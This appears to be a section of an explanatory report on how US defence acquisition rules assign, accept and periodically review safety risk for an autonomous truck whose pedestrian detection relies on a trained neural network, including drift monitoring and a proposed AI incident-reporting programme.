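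This scheme should keep the standard's practice of assigning a fixed risk level when required work is missing. If the truck's team had no evidence for claim C, the software's contribution to risk would stay High until the team supplied some, however well it wrote the rest of the argument. The programme would need formal approval for this tailoring. Before testing starts, it should also agree with the board which results would show that the main claim is false.

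## Accepting the remaining risk and reviewing it after retraining

The review board judges whether the evidence about the truck is good enough, but an official with the right authority must accept the remaining risk before the truck drives among people.

### Who may accept which risk

DoDI 5000.88 gives each risk level to a different official.

| Risk level | Who accepts it | User's representative |
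|---|---|---|
| High | Component acquisition executive, a service's top acquisition official | Must formally agree first |
| Serious | Programme executive officer (PEO) level, in charge of a group of programmes | Must formally agree first |
| Medium or Low | Programme manager | Takes part, but need not formally agree |

In a joint programme, these officials come from the lead service. The Department of Defense also requires programme reviews and fielding decisions to cover the status of every Serious and High risk.

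Under MIL-STD-882E, the user's representative is a command or agency equal in rank to the official accepting the risk. For trials, it is the command responsible for the people exposed. For fielding, it is a command designated under the Pentagon's old requirements process. A new process replaced that one in January 2026, according to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, so the truck's programme should get the designation confirmed in writing.

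The representative agrees that a stated risk can be accepted, but does not approve the design. Their most useful contribution is knowledge of how soldiers will use the truck. If they expect units to drive it outside the fence, they should not agree to accept a risk calculated for a fenced route.

Under the 2022 text of the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020), the programme manager decides, in consultation with the representative, which safety risks to reduce and which the programme can accept. This does not authorise the manager to sign the acceptance of a Serious or High risk. The April 2026 amendment may have changed the wording.

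### What the acquisition reforms changed

The 2025 and 2026 reforms changed titles and powers, but apparently not the rules for accepting safety risk. In early September 2026, *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official index of instructions, still listed the November 2020 text of DoDI 5000.88 with no amendments.

The main change is that portfolio acquisition executives (PAEs) are replacing program executive officers (PEOs). The Air Force renamed all its PEOs on 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). The U.S. Navy announced three more PAEs in May, for aviation, mission systems and munitions (*Navy Advances Acquisition Reform Strategy*, 2026). On the natural reading of DoDI 5000.88, PAEs now accept Serious risks.

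The Air Force also gave its new executives authority over major programme decisions, with some exceptions. Under DoDI 5000.88, only the component or defense acquisition executive can accept a High safety risk, but an executive who can approve production might assume they can accept one too.

The reforms may still affect how officials use their authority. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, from November 2025, gives the acquisition system a "mandate to accept more risk" and promises portfolio executives more control over money and system features. The phrase refers to acquisition in general, not safety specifically. But an executive under pressure to deliver the truck on time will also decide whether its Serious risks are acceptable. The user's representative is outside the acquisition chain, which makes their agreement more important.

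### The Army's materiel release

An Army truck also needs materiel release, the process under Army Regulation 770-3 that certifies equipment as safe, suitable and supportable before units receive it. *Application of Traditional Materiel Release Process to DoD Ethical Principles of AI* (Werner, 2023) lists the questions and documents for each of these three findings.

| Finding | Questions about the truck | Typical documents |
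|---|---|---|
| Safe | Has the team identified the hazards, and has it reduced the risks or obtained acceptance? | Safety data package, risk assessment, independent safety confirmation |
| Suitable | Does the truck meet its requirements, and is it reliable and secure enough? | Evaluation report, reliability statement, software quality statement |
| Supportable | Who will maintain the software and train the users? | Software supportability statement, training assessment, fielding plan |

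The truck needs all three findings, and they can conflict. Needless stops count against its reliability, so the team might raise the detection threshold to pass the suitability review, and the truck would then miss more people. Every document should therefore name the same weights file and threshold, so that nobody combines safety results from a low threshold with reliability results from a higher one.

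*Armaments Center Analysis of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Impacts* (Schumeg, 2022) lists the gaps that Army armaments engineers see in this process for learned components. The gaps include continuous learning, configuration management, ways to certify training data, assessing essential sensors, and users' trust.

Supportability is easy to overlook. To maintain ordinary software, the Army needs the source code and programmers who understand it. To maintain the truck's network, it also needs the training pictures, the exact training settings and people to label new pictures. If only the contractor has these, the Army can run the network but cannot properly repair it.

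The armaments centre turned its concerns into a plan of just over 100 initiatives, with one category for work after fielding. Werner reports that stakeholders endorsed the plan, but gives no results showing that it reduces risk. Werner expects the existing reliability statement to reveal bias because it covers performance across the expected operating conditions. For the truck, this would work only if testers reported results separately for crouching and standing people.

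### Two versions of the truck's risk statement

Suppose the team repeats its fenced-route test with the right share of crouching people, and the truck stops in all 6,000 encounters. The short version of the team's risk statement would be "The truck hits a person the network has not detected. The severity is Catastrophic, the probability is Remote, and the risk is Serious."

The longer version might look like this.

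| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Tested bound | With 95% confidence, the truck fails to stop in fewer than 5 of every 10,000 encounters like those staged. At two encounters per truck, the lifetime chance of a collision is below 1 in 1,000 for one truck and about 1 in 20 for the fleet of 50. |
| Conditions covered | Fenced route; daylight and dusk; dry weather and rain; all clothing issued before the test |
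| Unknown | Performance in snow; effect of any new clothing |
| Configuration | Fingerprint of the weights file, detection threshold, camera model |
| Rating | Remote and Serious if the truck stays parked in snow and the team tests new clothing before staff wear it; otherwise Occasional and High |

The longer version serves the official better because it shows that they can ban driving in snow, pay for winter tests or refuse to accept the risk. An official who reads only "Remote" might approve the truck for the whole year. If the truck then drove on one snowy day a year and failed to detect anyone in snow, the lifetime chance of a collision could reach about 0.6%, which is Occasional.

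The team must still assign the hazard to one cell of the risk matrix, because the cell determines who signs the risk acceptance. The team should base this choice on the upper bound of the failure probability rather than its best guess, and assume the component fails in any untested condition unless something keeps the truck out of it. With the snow ban, the hazard's probability level is Remote. If the base later wants to drive in snow, the team can prepare a separate assessment, because MIL-STD-882E allows several risk acceptances during a system's life.

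A written ban is a weak safeguard because a busy dispatcher may forget it. A sensor that keeps the truck parked when it detects snow would be better, and the team could test it.

The confidence level, which MIL-STD-882E does not set, can also change who must accept the risk. At 99% confidence instead of 95%, the lowest lifetime probability the same 6,000 encounters can support is about 1.5 in 1,000, which is Occasional. The risk then becomes High, and the component acquisition executive must accept it. The programme should agree the confidence level before testing so that nobody can choose it afterwards to get the risk accepted by a more convenient authority.

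Busy officials may skip to the rating if the statement is longer, so the team should keep it to one page and put the limits on use next to the rating.

### When nobody can complete a rigor task

The test results are not enough to lower the truck's risk from High to Serious. The network alone commands the brakes, so its software criticality index (SwCI) is 1, and any unfinished task makes its contribution to risk High. Normally the programme manager can pay to finish the task. But if the task is to find the network's intended behaviour in its code, it cannot be completed at any level of funding, and the manager can only ask an official to accept the High risk.

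| Index | Task that nobody can fully complete on a network | Risk level this sets | Who would accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwCI 1 | Design and code analysis of the learned behaviour | High | Component acquisition executive |
| SwCI 2 | Design analysis of the learned behaviour | Serious | Portfolio acquisition executive or PEO |
| SwCI 3 | Tracing requirements to weights, if the programme adopted that task | Medium | Programme manager |
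| SwCI 4 | None, since only testing is required | No automatic level if testing is complete | Depends on the hazard's rating |

If programmes apply this literally, the rating stops distinguishing good networks from bad ones. A network with 600,000 clean encounters and an untested one would both be rated High at SwCI 1. Teams would also have a reason to argue for a lower control category instead of improving the truck.

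It is better to get formal approval for substitute tasks before development starts. The High rating would then apply only until the team completed those substitutes, after which the truck could be rated Serious. Without that approval, the statement should give both results: "High because of incomplete tasks; tests support Remote." The component acquisition executive would still have to sign, but would know that the High rating came from a task that does not suit networks, not from a failed test.

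Local rules can prohibit even this option. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex does not let staff submit for review any hazard analysis that leaves a High risk to people. At Arnold, the truck's team would have to reduce the risk or seek an exception.

### Changes that reopen the assessment

A risk acceptance covers a particular truck used in a particular way. Werner notes that using equipment outside its intended form, fit and function after materiel release is cause for a new evaluation. For a learned component, a change in the truck's surroundings can matter as much as a change to the truck.

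| Change | New risk assessment? | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Yes | All tests of the network and the full set of staged encounters |
| New training pictures, but no retraining yet | Not unless they reveal errors in the test data | Data checks |
| Lower detection threshold | Yes, for needless braking | Replays of empty roads, to count false stops |
| Higher detection threshold | Yes, for missed people | Replays of staged encounters; restage any in which the score did not reach the new threshold before the truck braked |
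| New camera or lens | Yes | Staged encounters with the new equipment |
| New place of use | Yes | Encounter counts, and staged encounters in any new conditions |

The same rules apply when a vendor makes the change.

If the Army sends the same truck to a second base, where it will encounter 20 people over its life instead of two, the upper bound on the lifetime probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, even though the network hasn't changed. The hazard is now Occasional and the risk High, so the portfolio executive's signature is no longer enough to accept it.

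After retraining, the team can look for obvious problems before paying for staged trials. Contractors working with Werner and colleagues tested a network that steers one simulated car behind another. They used an optimisation program to search for movements of the lead car that would make the network behave dangerously, and found some that caused a collision and others that sent the following car off the road. Another search found wrong turns only in situations that could not occur in the simulation, so engineers have to check whether each failure is realistic.

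A search like this can quickly reject a bad network, but it cannot replace the 6,000 encounters, because finding no failure does not give an upper bound on the failure rate. At one encounter a minute, the full test takes 100 hours. A team that retrained every month would need 1,200 hours of trials a year, so it makes sense to collect improvements and retrain once or twice a year, unless someone finds a dangerous fault.

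### Monitoring drift in service

Drift is a gradual change in the inputs or in the network's performance on them. The team cannot detect it by waiting for collisions, because at two encounters per truck the fleet will meet only about 100 people in its service life, and the expected number of failures at the tested bound is 0.05.

The team can instead use the roadside cameras to count encounters. If the trucks last ten years, the fleet should meet about ten people a year. Twenty or more in one year would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so a count that high would probably mean that the fence has a gap or that staff have started using the road. If the higher rate continued, the upper bound would double to 2 in 1,000, and the risk would become High.

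Regular tests with a dummy can reveal a sudden loss of performance. If the truck has begun to miss 3% of people, 100 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one miss. Those runs are enough to find a badly scratched lens, but far too few to confirm a miss rate of 5 in 10,000.

The scores can give an earlier warning. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the dummy's average score falls from 0.9 in summer to 0.6 in a wet autumn. The truck still stops every time, but the team should investigate the drop before the truck fails to stop. Stable scores are weaker evidence, because people who look different from the dummy may get different scores.

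The team should decide in advance which results will stop the trucks. Otherwise, the people who depend on the deliveries may find reasons to keep the trucks running during an investigation.

### Review intervals at the Air Force test centre

Arnold's rules of May 2026 set fixed review dates for hazards at its own test facilities. The truck's programme could borrow from these rules, although they do not cover fielded weapons or vehicles elsewhere.

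| Arnold's risk level | Matching level in MIL-STD-882E | Longest time between reviews |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | One year |
| Medium | Serious | Two years |
| Low | Medium or Low | Three years |

A modification or a serious mishap requires an earlier review. An overdue analysis loses its approval, which invalidates the safety plan that depends on it. Work can then continue only if the official who accepts the risk approves a waiver. This rule is useful for a learned component because an old acceptance expires unless somebody renews it.

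Two years is a long time between reviews of the truck's Serious risk, since staff could change their clothing and habits several times in that period. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex also requires a review when construction or repair work could change a hazard. That requirement would cover a new repair yard beside the road, but it would not cover staff wearing new winter coats. The truck's programme should add its own review triggers, such as new clothing, an unexpected number of encounters or a failure to detect a dummy.

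The paperwork also limits how often a team can retrain. Arnold asks for revised analyses at least 25 working days (about five weeks) before the desired approval date. A team that retrained monthly would always be waiting for approval of one network while training the next.

### A proposed reporting programme for AI incidents

If the truck fails to detect a mechanic and a supervisor stops it in time, the people running other programmes that use the same base model would benefit from knowing. DoDI 5000.88 requires the lead systems engineer to support investigations of the two most serious classes of mishap, but this doesn't cover a missed detection that hurts nobody.

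A House subcommittee proposed a wider reporting system in May 2026, in its draft of the defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027, H.R. 8800. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the Pentagon would appoint an official to collect, track and analyse reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and make sure they are corrected. An incident would include an event in which an AI system "causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm", works outside its approved limits or performs materially worse, so the mechanic's near miss would probably qualify.

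Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could make protected reports. But the protection for companies is narrow, because the draft only bars adverse contract action based on a good-faith report "alone". Wiley Rein also warns that the definitions are very broad and that contractors may become more reluctant to show the government unfinished models. That would hurt a programme like the truck's, which needs to see a network's weaknesses early.

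The plan was still a draft on 2 June 2026, and the full House Armed Services Committee was due to consider it on 4 June. Contractors should treat it as a proposal unless they can find it in an enacted law. In the meantime, the truck's programme can write a similar duty into its contract, requiring the company to report every missed person, even if no one was hurt, along with the camera recording and the version of the weights.
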